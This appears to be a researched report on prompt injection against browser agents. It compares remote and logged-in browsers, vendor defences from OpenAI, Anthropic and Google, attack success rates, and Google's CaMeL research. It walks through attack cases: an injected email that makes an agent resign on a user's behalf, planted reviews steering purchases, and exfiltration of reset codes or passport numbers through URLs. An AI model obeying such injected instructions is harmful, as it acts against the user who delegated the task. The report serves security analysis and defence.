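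Real attacks also support the comparison. In 2025, outside researchers showed OpenAI an email that posed as a routine follow-up about staff records and instructed ChatGPT to retrieve an employee's details, which worked half the time in testing. OpenAI says that filters usually miss such messages because detecting them is as difficult as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Anthropic similarly concluded from its phishing exercise that a human contractor who received the same script "would have done the same thing".

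Software can be restricted in ways a person can't. A support worker has to read a complaint to answer it and can't forget it before deciding on the refund, but a quarantine design can keep the complaint away from the model that issues refunds. Copies of a model also share weaknesses, so an attack that works on one user's agent will probably work on many others. A fix can spread just as widely, as when OpenAI sent the retrained model from its December update to every Atlas user.

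The history of computer viruses also supports hard limits. In October 2025, Stuckey said the lesson from the viruses of the early 2000s was that everyone needs to understand responsible usage. Willison replied that the average user never really learned to avoid viruses, and that the fight against them has gone much better on mobile platforms, which tightly restrict what software can do.

Choosing the limits is harder for a general-purpose agent than for a customer support agent. A company can cap the amount a support agent can refund. But a user who asks an agent to answer email wants it to write to other people, mention private information and sometimes follow instructions in a message. An attacker wants the agent to do the same things for someone other than the user, and no simple cap would block the attacker's requests while allowing the user's.

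## Why did browser agents move from remote machines into users' logged-in browsers?

A browser agent can work in a browser on a remote machine, which starts with no accounts signed in, or in the user's own browser, which is probably signed in to email, several shops and a bank. Most early products used remote machines. From mid-2025, vendors began putting agents into users' own browsers, mainly because so many of the tasks people want done require a login. By late 2026, OpenAI had gone back to giving its agent separate browsers, but users could now sign in to accounts there and stay signed in.

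### The sequence of releases

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released a public beta of computer use, which lets a model operate a desktop from screenshots (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*). Anthropic did not host a machine for it, so developers had to provide their own (Willison, 2024, *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*). In its documentation, Anthropic warned of prompt injection and suggested isolating Claude from sensitive data. According to *Claude Controls Computers*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic strongly recommended a sandbox, such as a Docker container, with limited access to the disk and the web.

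OpenAI and Google then ran the machines themselves, until the user's own browser became the usual choice.

| Agent | Release | Where the agent browses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computer use | October 2024 | A machine the developer supplies |
| OpenAI's Operator | January 2025 | Remote browser |
| Google's Project Mariner (for subscribers) | May 2025 | Remote browser |
| Perplexity's Comet | July 2025 | User's own browser |
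| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Remote browser |
| Claude for Chrome | August 2025 | User's own browser |
| ChatGPT Atlas | October 2025 | User's own browser |
| Chrome's auto browse | January 2026 | User's own browser |
| Google's Gemini Spark | May 2026 | Remote browser, plus the user's own Chrome from July |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | July 2026 | Remote browser, with sign-ins from August |

The table simplifies the history. Google first showed Mariner in December 2024 as an extension in the user's own Chrome and only later moved it to virtual machines.

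OpenAI and Google have closed four of these products. OpenAI moved Operator's functions into ChatGPT agent and later withdrew ChatGPT agent too, according to its help page *ChatGPT agent*. Google shut down Mariner in May 2026, according to Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears*. OpenAI announced the end of Atlas in July, and its post *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users until 9 August to save their bookmarks.

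Anthropic first offered Claude for Chrome, now called Claude in Chrome, to 1,000 subscribers. It opened the beta to every paid plan on 18 December 2025, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, and made the extension generally available in August 2026.

### What a remote browser isolates

ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a separate computer and keeps its own cookies, the small files that websites use to remember who is signed in. In *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says the cloud browser does not use the open tabs, history, saved passwords, extensions or existing sign-ins of the user's personal browser. It also cannot access files on the user's computer unless the user supplies them some other way. A web page that hijacks the agent in a fresh remote browser can therefore steal very little beyond what the user typed into the request.

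Each sign-in reduces that protection. In two showcase tasks, Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* looked for a furniture order in an email inbox and a family recipe in Google Drive. Both tasks required access to a real account, even though the browser ran on a virtual machine. Connected apps create the same exposure without a browser sign-in. In OpenAI's example, a user lets ChatGPT agent check their calendar and email while it looks for a restaurant. A malicious comment on a web page could direct the agent to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to an attacker's site.

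Vendors have tried to keep passwords away from the model. With ChatGPT agent, the user took over the remote browser to sign in, and OpenAI captured no screenshots while the user was in control. The cloud browser has a secure sign-in form, and a second model checks for phishing before the form appears. These measures protect the password, but a hijacked agent that is already signed in can act in the account without it.

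The login session also outlasts the task. In Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*, Steffen Zahn points out that the cookie left behind, now stored on an OpenAI computer, is enough to get into the account without a password or second factor. Google's experimental Gemini Agent also saves sign-in cookies for later sessions, according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*. Someone who uses a remote browser for months without clearing it could end up logged in to nearly as many accounts there as in their own browser.

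### What the user's own browser adds

In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic called browser-using AI "inevitable" because so much work happens in browsers. It also said that competing agents were already emerging, which made work on their safety urgent. A year later, in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company said that many workplace tools, such as internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals, have no direct connection to Claude, but an agent in the user's browser can reach them with the user's existing logins.

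According to *The new era of browsing*, Google's early testers used auto browse to collect tax documents, check whether they had paid their bills, file expense reports and manage subscriptions. An agent limited to public pages could do almost none of these tasks.

Agents are also interrupted less often in the user's local browser. Gemini Spark can work in either a local or a remote browser. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that in local Chrome, Spark can use every site the user is signed in to and, with permission, sign in to others with saved passwords. In the remote browser, the task stops at a sign-in page until the user takes over. Some sites also block remote agents, and OpenAI warns that this can happen even when the same site works normally in the user's own browser.

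One practical advantage of remote browsers is that they keep working after the user closes their laptop. Google evidently still thought access to users' logged-in accounts was worth having. It launched Spark with only a remote browser, and about ten weeks later *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026) announced that Spark could use those accounts for errands such as scheduling apartment viewings.

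Agents in the user's browser still had some restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the Atlas agent couldn't run code, download files, install extensions or access other apps and files on the computer. Chrome uses a control called Agent Origin Sets to restrict auto browse to sites relevant to the task. But by default, the agent now had access to the user's logged-in sessions, which a fresh remote browser would not have had.

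Anthropic protects those sessions mostly with model-level defences, which it said gave it the confidence to make Claude in Chrome generally available. The 2025 pilot blocked financial sites, but Claude now asks permission before opening them. In *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Anthropic still strongly advises against using the extension for financial accounts, medical information or "work accounts with sensitive company data". That advice is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's advertising of the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals, many of which hold such data.

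### Logged-out mode and Watch Mode

Atlas's optional logged-out mode restored some of the lost isolation. In this mode, the agent ignored the browser's existing cookies and could use an account only with the user's specific approval, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. Users had to decide when to turn it on. Stuckey advised keeping logged-in mode for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Willison called logged-out mode "very smart" and said he often has coding agents test websites in a browser without his logged-in sessions, but he objected to making ordinary users decide when logging in is safe.

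The limits of the first version of ChatGPT's cloud browser were a reason to move agents into users' logged-in browsers. In July 2026 it worked only on public pages and stopped if a site asked for a login or a payment. The tasks OpenAI suggested then included checking restaurant availability, finding an item in stock nearby, comparing flights and requesting quotes through public forms. After sign-ins arrived on 25 August, OpenAI added examples such as comparing plans inside a utility account, saving apartment listings and updating records in accounting software.

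Those additions show fairly well what an agent can't do without a login. It can find and compare things, but it can't see the user's own records or change anything in their name on a site that requires an account. The strict version lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI had described the limits as applying "at launch" and may always have planned to lift them, so the short run isn't evidence that users rejected it.

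Watch Mode was meant to keep users present while the Atlas agent worked on certain sensitive sites, such as a bank's. The agent was supposed to warn the user when it reached one of these sites and pause if they switched to another tab. Watch Mode turned on automatically, but only on sites OpenAI had selected. The day after Atlas launched, Willison tried GitHub and an online banking site, and the agent kept working on both after he switched to another application. This was one person's test of two sites, but it showed that users couldn't assume a banking site was covered.

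Even when it works, Watch Mode doesn't restrict what the agent can reach. It gives an attentive user the chance to stop an attack, if they recognise it in time. Having to watch also removes much of the reason for delegating a task. This conflicts with the design of the cloud browser, which continues after the user has left and stops only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

### Separate profiles for the agent

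A browser profile is a self-contained set of cookies, history and saved passwords. Giving the agent its own profile keeps it on the user's computer but away from their existing sessions. The user can sign in to just the one or two sites a task needs, so a hijacked agent could misuse those accounts rather than everything in the main browser.

The ChatGPT desktop app, which replaced Atlas, has a built-in browser that keeps its own browser state by default, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Users can easily give up this separation. OpenAI offers a Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing profile, and ChatGPT may suggest switching to Chrome when it could use a session already open there.

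Brave, whose researchers published the Comet attack, also chose a separate profile when it released an experimental version of its own agent for early testers in December 2025. Anthropic recommends using a separate profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts, but users have to create it themselves. Otherwise, Claude in Chrome works with whatever accounts the user is logged in to.

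A separate profile accumulates sign-ins, which is also a weakness of a remote browser. It also gives the computer itself less protection. For example, the built-in browser can download files, which the Atlas agent could not do.

### Reordering groceries in three browsers

A user might ask an agent to repeat last week's grocery order on a shop's site where an outsider has planted instructions in a product review.

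In ChatGPT's cloud browser, the agent first asks permission to visit the shop, then stops at the login page. In July 2026 the task would have ended there. Now the user types a password and perhaps a security code, and the agent can open the order history, fill the basket and ask for confirmation before paying. Next week it can probably skip the login. If the review hijacks the agent, the attacker could tamper with the basket or read the delivery address, but couldn't access the user's email or bank unless the user has also signed in to them in that browser or connected them to ChatGPT.

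In Atlas's logged-out mode, the agent could not have seen last week's order, so the user would have had to name the shop and type out the list. The agent could then have checked prices and stock, and perhaps filled a guest basket, but many shops require an account before they deliver. In that mode, a hijacked agent could have recommended the wrong products or leaked the shopping list. The user could also have approved a login to the grocery shop alone, which would have made the reorder possible without giving the agent access to any other account. That seems like the best compromise for this task, though it adds a step.

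An agent in a logged-in browser can start working on a request almost immediately. When OpenAI demonstrated its agent at the launch of Atlas, the agent did not have to be told that the user shopped at Safeway through Instacart, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Atlas Browser With Built-In Agent Mode*. On 28 January 2026, Parisa Tabriz, who runs Chrome, demonstrated Google's auto browse by having it reorder a jacket. It asked for permission and then signed in with credentials from Google's password manager (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

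Stuckey gave filling a shopping cart as an example of a relatively safe logged-in task, compared with telling an agent to review all of someone's email and do whatever is needed. He was right that a narrow request gives an attacker fewer opportunities, since the agent has no reason to open the inbox and doing so should look suspicious. But the user is still signed in to their email while the agent shops, so the agent can get into the inbox if the planted review does lead it there.

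## How far do model-level defences protect browser agents?

Suppose a planted review tells a shopping agent to open the user's inbox, and the user is signed in. Most of the protection comes from the model's training and from classifiers that check what the agent reads and does. These defences have improved a great deal since 2025, and in recent tests by their own makers, the best agents resist nearly every attack placed in a web page. But an attack success rate applies only to the model and attacks tested, and it can rise quickly when attacks improve. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a better-trained attacker had raised the rate for one of its models from under 3% to over 90% on the same coding tasks.

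### How OpenAI trained the Atlas agent

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. OpenAI used another language model for much of this work on Atlas. It trained this attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for hijacking the browser agent so that, over many attempts, it learned to repeat what worked.

The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against that text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection and submits a final version only after several rounds of testing. The full record is much more useful than a pass or fail result because the attacks OpenAI cared about, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer, can take dozens of steps.

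In OpenAI's published example, an attacker placed an email in a test user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent found the email, followed its instructions, and resigned on the user's behalf without ever writing the reply.

OpenAI then uses the successful attacks for adversarial training, retraining the agent to ignore the injected instructions and keep to the user's request. This training concentrates on attacks that the current version fails to resist. OpenAI also uses the records to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. Unlike outsiders, it can read reasoning that it hides from users and use far more computing power, but an outsider needs only one attack that OpenAI's search missed.

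OpenAI gave no success rates with the December 2025 update, so nobody outside could tell how much it had helped. Numbers came in 2026 with GPT-Red, a more powerful automated attacker. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs (post-training turns a raw language model into a usable assistant) and built it into the training of its production models. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% failure rate covered only direct attacks. Indirect ones, which browser agents mostly face, succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. By September the failure rate on indirect attacks had fallen to 0.21% with the next model, as reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is a document in which a lab sets out a model's safety tests.)

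That is an eighteenfold improvement, but on OpenAI's own GPT-Red tests, and GPT-Red had also helped to train the model, so some of the gain may come from training on similar attacks. An outside benchmark found a smaller improvement. *FrontierBreach*, from the AI security company PromptArmor, adapts attacks that the company discovered in real products to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra. As a security company, PromptArmor has a reason to publish alarming numbers, and its test doesn't cover browsers. Still, a fourfold improvement seems a safer estimate than an eighteenfold one for attacks that OpenAI didn't generate itself.

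### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic combines training with checks on the agent's input and output. It says it trains Claude on simulated web content containing prompt injections and rewards it for refusing to follow them. Checks that Anthropic calls prompt injection probes inspect each tool result, such as the text of a page, before the model acts on it. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that examines the model's proposed action and can block it.

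Anthropic points out that the two checks examine different things. Wording that hides an instruction from the first check does not hide a strange action from the second. The second check has less evidence of an attack when the harmful action looks ordinary, such as sending an email to a colleague.

Perplexity described similar layers for Comet in October 2025. Classifiers look for hidden instructions before the agent acts, prompts remind the model to follow the user's request, and the user has to confirm sensitive actions. Google's Chrome also uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to vet proposed actions.

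### Claude's browser figures since 2025

Anthropic has published more attack success rates than its rivals, so its browser agent is the easiest to follow over time. When it announced the Claude for Chrome pilot in August 2025, it reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 1%, against an internal attacker that tried and combined techniques already known to work. That rate was still a "meaningful risk", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

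The next results looked much worse. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, were 80.4% without safeguards and 7.4% with them, according to hugobowne's summary in *Prompt Injection Robustness*.

| Reported | Model | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Internal adaptive attacker | – | About 1% |
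| April 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 148 scenarios | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 148 scenarios | 0.7% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts at each | 2.6% of attempts | 0% |

With safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about seven times the November figure. The test had changed, though, so this doesn't mean the model is seven times easier to fool than its predecessor. Only rows from the same test are directly comparable. The two April rows come from the same test, and they show a very large difference between models.

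In July 2026 Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder wrote in its headline that the model may have solved browser-based prompt injection. Two months later Anthropic tested the model again on 110 environments that no model had seen in training. Attacks succeeded in seven of them with safeguards off and in none with auto mode on.

With safeguards off, Claude Fable 5.1 failed in ten of the same 110 environments, partly because of another safety system. When a classifier flags a request as possibly involving hacking or dangerous biology, it passes the request to an older Claude model. Of the 29 attacks that worked, 21 did so after such a handover. Anthropic checked all 29 and rated the scenarios as low in severity. It also points out that the probes always run in Claude Cowork, the product it used for the test, so the configuration without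 safeguards doesn't exist there.

The zeros with auto mode are impressive, but 110 scenarios are too few to establish a very low failure rate. If the true rate across scenarios like these were 2.7%, a test of 110 would still show no failures about one time in twenty. The red teamers had also developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and nobody had tuned them to defeat Fable 5.1 or auto mode.

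An agent's resistance to attack also depends on how it perceives the page. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had broken through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Fable 5.1 is far more resistant, but it too is most vulnerable when operating a graphical interface. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time in that setting, 0.3% in coding and never in tasks that used other tools. Many browser agents work from screenshots and clicks, so the 4.1% figure is probably the most relevant to them.

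### What does a rate of 0.1% mean?

Claude Opus 4.7's rates on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark were about 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive ones. If every attempt were an independent draw with the same odds, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The reported figure is lower, even though adapting should help the attacker. This is probably because attempts at the same target tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 7% of the test scenarios have a weakness that gives each attempt a 1.4% chance of success, and the other 93% have none. A single attempt would still succeed 0.1% of the time on average, but at least one of 100 attempts would succeed in only about 5.3% of scenarios.

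Rounding could also explain the gap, because a true rate of 0.055% might appear as "about 0.1%" and would give 5.4% after 100 independent attempts. Results for an older model are harder to attribute to rounding. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Some targets evidently resisted nearly every attempt, while others were compromised early.

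At a rate of 0.1%, a million visits to hostile pages, with one attempt per visit, would produce about 1,000 hijacked agents on average. Correlation between the outcomes doesn't change that average, but it means that a single effective attack might hijack all 1,000 agents while the other attacks fail. This is more worrying than 1,000 pages hijacking one agent each, and probably more realistic, because an attacker can practise on their own copy of the product and publish only the version that works. The success rate for that version could be far above 0.1%.

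At the reported rate, a hundred adaptive attempts against each of a million users would hijack 50,000 to 60,000 agents. Such a campaign would be much harder to carry out, because the attacker would have to see how each agent responded while avoiding detection.

### Could falling rates make isolation unnecessary?

There is a serious case that model-level defences could protect browser agents. With auto mode on, Fable 5.1 withstood 1,100 attempts in the browser test. In a separate test of desktop use without safeguards, only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, even though the attacker had optimised directly against the test cases. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and said this excited him more than its other scores. If an ordinary user meets one hostile page a year and the agent resists 999 in 1,000 such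 pages, the user could reasonably worry more about phishing and stolen passwords.

Isolation can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, as it did under FIDES, while better training doesn't make the agent less useful unless the model becomes too suspicious of harmless pages. Training can help with attacks that isolation misses, such as the invoice that tells the agent to report a false total. A model that recognises the instruction as suspicious can report the real amount.

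The labs can also keep improving their models, because they can search for attacks with more computing power than most criminals have and send the corrected model to everyone at once. Real attackers usually don't know exactly what the user has asked for or what else is in the agent's context, and each failed attempt could expose them.

Attackers adapt to defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence using automated search, reinforcement learning and human effort. Against most of the 12, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had found rates near zero for the majority. Those tests had mostly used attacks that weren't designed to beat the defence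 in question.

Anthropic's results from September 2026 show a similar reversal. Those earlier defences were mainly academic proposals, and a lab that trains its models against adaptive attackers should do better. Gray Swan built an automated attacker called Shade, trained it on 40 coding scenarios, and then trained a stronger version for longer on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran both versions on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning.

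| Model | First attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The probes stopped most attacks on Opus 5, the model Cherny had praised in July, but at least one attempt still got through in each of the 40 scenarios. The probes helped Sonnet 5 much less.

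Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive" test because the attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test, which is a fair reason not to treat 91% as a programmer's everyday risk. The scenarios also involved coding, and nobody has published the same comparison for browsers. Fable 5.1 itself did far better than its row suggests. All the successful attacks came after a handover to the older model, and none worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. That result is encouraging, although those requests may have been easier because the classifier had already diverted the ones that looked most like hacking.

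The comparison undermines the inference that a product with a low attack success rate is safe. Anyone looking only at the first column would have rated Opus 5 more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1, and could not have predicted the second column. A similar but smaller change occurred on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections. In July, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. In September, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results, the figure was 4.8%.

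Comparisons between companies are just as fragile. On that benchmark, Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 1.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. On PromptArmor's office tasks, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 10.0%, worse than GPT-6 Astra and two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Argon (4.3%) and Carbon (2.4%). The margins of error for Fable 5.2 and Astra overlap. Gemini 4 Carbon looks like the strongest of these models, but its score may worsen once attackers practise on it.

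Losses also depend on how much an agent can reach. In its account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic wrote that better models and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do "only grows" as agents gain access. If attacks succeed a tenth as often and people respond by connecting accounts with ten times as much to lose, their expected loss stays the same.

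## How much of Google's CaMeL research reached Gemini and Chrome?

Google has adopted one idea from CaMeL but not most of its mechanism. When Chrome's agent proposes an action, a second model that doesn't read web pages decides whether the action serves the user's request, and the browser limits which sites the agent can use. But the model that proposes actions does read web pages, and Google doesn't describe keeping the record of each value's origin that CaMeL's checks depend on. Gemini's defences in Workspace, Google's suite of email, calendar and document apps, have even less in common with CaMeL.

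### Training Gemini against automated attackers

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested and retrained Gemini. In the main test, a user asks Gemini to summarize an email or calendar event in which an attacker has planted instructions. The conversation also contains private information, such as a passport number, and the attack succeeds if Gemini uses a tool to pass that information on. The attacker doesn't know the number or the rest of the conversation, so the same planted text has to work across hundreds of different conversations. In every setting, at least one of three automated attack methods succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.0 more than 70% of the time. A highly effective attack cost less than $10 to create.

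To train Gemini 2.5, the researchers used the same methods to generate thousands of successful injections, then paired them with responses that did what the user asked and ignored the attacker. They then ran new attacks on the retrained model. The table shows how often the best attack of each kind obtained a passport number.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
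|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (readable text) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (readable text) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random-looking text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Training stopped almost all the attacks that used random-looking text, but the readable ones still often worked. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may be why TAP attacks still nearly always succeeded against that tool. When the researchers reused attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%, and they say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had run only that test. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) called Gemini 2.5 the company's "most secure model family to date", a modest claim given how easily attackers had beaten its predecessor.

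Shi and colleagues write that training should "never be relied upon in isolation" and that a system-level defence such as CaMeL could complement it. They leave how to combine the two to future work. They say a defence is unlikely to reach production if it significantly harms Gemini's general capabilities. The banking reruns suggest that this condition would be hard for CaMeL to meet.

### The layers around Gemini in Workspace

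Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes the protections around the trained model. If a user asks Gemini to summarize an email thread that contains an injection, classifiers are meant to remove the malicious content before Gemini uses it. Google was still rolling out these classifiers at the time. It also surrounds the content with reminders to do the user's task and ignore any other instructions.

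If the injection gets past both and Gemini's answer includes an image from an outside address, the software blocks the image, because requesting it could send private data to the attacker. The software also removes suspicious links, which it identifies with the help of Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous sites. Risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event, may trigger a confirmation prompt. When one of these defences stops an attack, Gemini notifies the user and links to a help article.

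The image rule is deterministic, so it blocks that route even if an injection has fully compromised the model. The link check is weaker because it might not flag a newly created site. Neither stops an email that Gemini has read from influencing which tool Gemini uses next, which is what CaMeL is mainly designed to prevent.

Workspace may have moved a little closer to CaMeL since then. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes a central Policy Engine that governs confirmations, link handling and "tool chaining". Gavish doesn't explain "tool chaining", but the term suggests rules about which tools Gemini may use one after another. Such a rule might stop Gemini from sending an email right after reading a stranger's document, much as FIDES would. However, Gavish doesn't mention labels that follow the data.

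Gavish values these rules mainly because Google can block a newly discovered attack by changing a configuration file, which is faster than retraining a model. CaMeL's rules have the more ambitious aim of stopping attacks that nobody has seen before. Google also runs simulated attacks with each defence switched on and off, but Gavish gives no attack success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each defence contributes.

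### How Chrome vets an action

Chrome's agent needs tighter limits because it works in the user's logged-in browser. In December 2025, Parker described the checks around the planner, the Gemini model that reads pages and chooses what to do next.

While the planner works, a classifier examines each page for injections and can block actions that result from content it flags. Before Chrome performs an action the planner proposes, such as clicking a button, a separate Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered text of the page. If it vetoes the action, it gives the planner feedback and lets it try something else, which helps the planner recover from a mistake but also gives a hijacked planner another attempt. After repeated failures, the planner can hand the task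 back to the user.

Agent Origin Sets limit where the agent can go. An origin is roughly a single website. For each task, the full design has two lists:

- Read-only origins, whose content the planner may read.
- Read-writable origins, where the agent may also click and type.

Chrome hides everything else from the planner, including adverts from unlisted origins that appear inside a permitted page. If the planner tries to visit a new site, a variant of the critic checks whether the site is relevant to the task, again without seeing web content. A model therefore determines what goes on the lists, and the browser enforces them. A hijacked planner can't open the user's bank account unless that model classifies the bank as relevant.

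Chrome also restricts web addresses generated by the model to ones that are already known and public. A hijacked agent could leak a passport number just by opening an address on the attacker's site with the number written into it, but an address containing a newly stolen secret should fail this check. The check is ordinary code and doesn't need to detect the attack.

Chrome also checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records, and asks for confirmation before the agent visits one. It asks again before the agent signs in with a saved password, which the model can't access directly. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" first. Chrome probably relies at least partly on a model to recognise which click completes a purchase. When auto browse launched in January 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported that users had to press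 the buy or post button themselves. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, wrote that Chrome requires human approval "before any high-stakes action is committed", a stronger commitment than Parker's.

### Has the full version of Origin Sets shipped?

Chrome began with a simpler version that tracks only the read-writable set. Parker said that Google couldn't find the right balance without seeing how the limits affected people's tasks, and that it would adjust them to "reduce unnecessary friction while improving security".

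The read-only list matters when the agent needs information from a site but has no reason to act there. If a user asks the agent to buy a present that a friend suggested by email, the full design could let it read the mailbox without letting it send or delete messages. With only a read-writable list, Chrome would have to either add the mailbox, which would also let a hijacked agent send messages, or not use the list to restrict reading. Parker doesn't say which Chrome did.

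It is unclear whether Google has since shipped the full version. In August 2026, Berschadski wrote that Chrome confines an agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but did not distinguish between reading and writing. Google may have shipped the read-only list without announcing it, or held it back because one list already caused enough friction.

### Chrome and CaMeL compared

Google says that the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the critic. Unlike those designs, Chrome uses the same model to read pages and plan actions. The critic, which is shielded from the pages, can only approve or reject the actions that model proposes.

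| | CaMeL | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| When the system plans | Before it reads any untrusted data | At every step, after reading the page |
| What checks an action | Code that applies written policies | A model that compares the action with the user's goal |
| What the check considers | The source and permitted readers of each value | Metadata about the action |
| What limits the agent's reach | The steps in the program | A list of sites that a model approves and the browser enforces |

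Planning at every step makes Chrome's agent much more flexible than CaMeL. If a shop's website unexpectedly requires a size or a delivery date, the planner reads the request and responds. CaMeL's program needs a branch for that possibility before the agent visits the site. Google hasn't said why it didn't use CaMeL's fixed plans in Chrome, but flexibility seems the most likely reason.

CaMeL can block a reasonable-looking email because of where the recipient's address came from, whereas Chrome's critic has to judge whether the action looks reasonable.

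### One injected shopping page in both systems

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest medium blue T-shirt from a particular shop, and a stranger's review on the shop's page contains instructions for agents.

The review might contain an instruction to fetch something from the user's email. In CaMeL, the privileged model has already written a program that searches the shop, gets a product number from the quarantined model and adds that product to the basket. The quarantined model reads the review, but no line of the program opens the mailbox, so the attack fails. In Chrome, the planner reads the review and may follow the instruction by proposing to visit the mailbox. The model that approves new sites should reject the visit, because email has nothing to do with buying this T-shirt, and the critic could also veto it. Chrome will probably stop the attack too, but only if at least one model makes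 the right decision.

A subtler review might steer the agent towards an overpriced shirt. CaMeL's quarantined model could then return the wrong product number, which would look just like the right one. A policy could reject any product chosen from web page text, but it would also block every legitimate purchase of this kind. Chrome's planner could pick the same shirt, and its critic would probably approve because the user asked for a shirt. In both systems, the user has to notice the mistake before paying.

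CaMeL's advantage is clearest when a task involves two accounts. If the user asks for the shirt that Priya recommended in an email, both the mailbox and the shop are relevant. A hijacked planner could copy private text from the mailbox into a public question on the product page. Even the full version of Origin Sets would allow this, because it lets data from any listed site pass to the writable ones. To stop the leak, the critic would have to flag the question as unrelated to the task, or the user would have to reject it at a confirmation prompt. Data-loss rules, available to companies that pay for Chrome Enterprise Premium, might also catch it.

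In CaMeL, the text from the mailbox would carry a tag listing who may read it. If someone had written a policy covering the shop's question form, the interpreter could use that tag to block any public post of the text, without analyzing its wording.

### How well does the critic work?

Google's accounts of Chrome's design don't include an attack success rate for the critic. Parker says Google tests Chrome with automatically generated malicious sites and uses the success rates to guide its engineers, but doesn't report the numbers. Google also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries.

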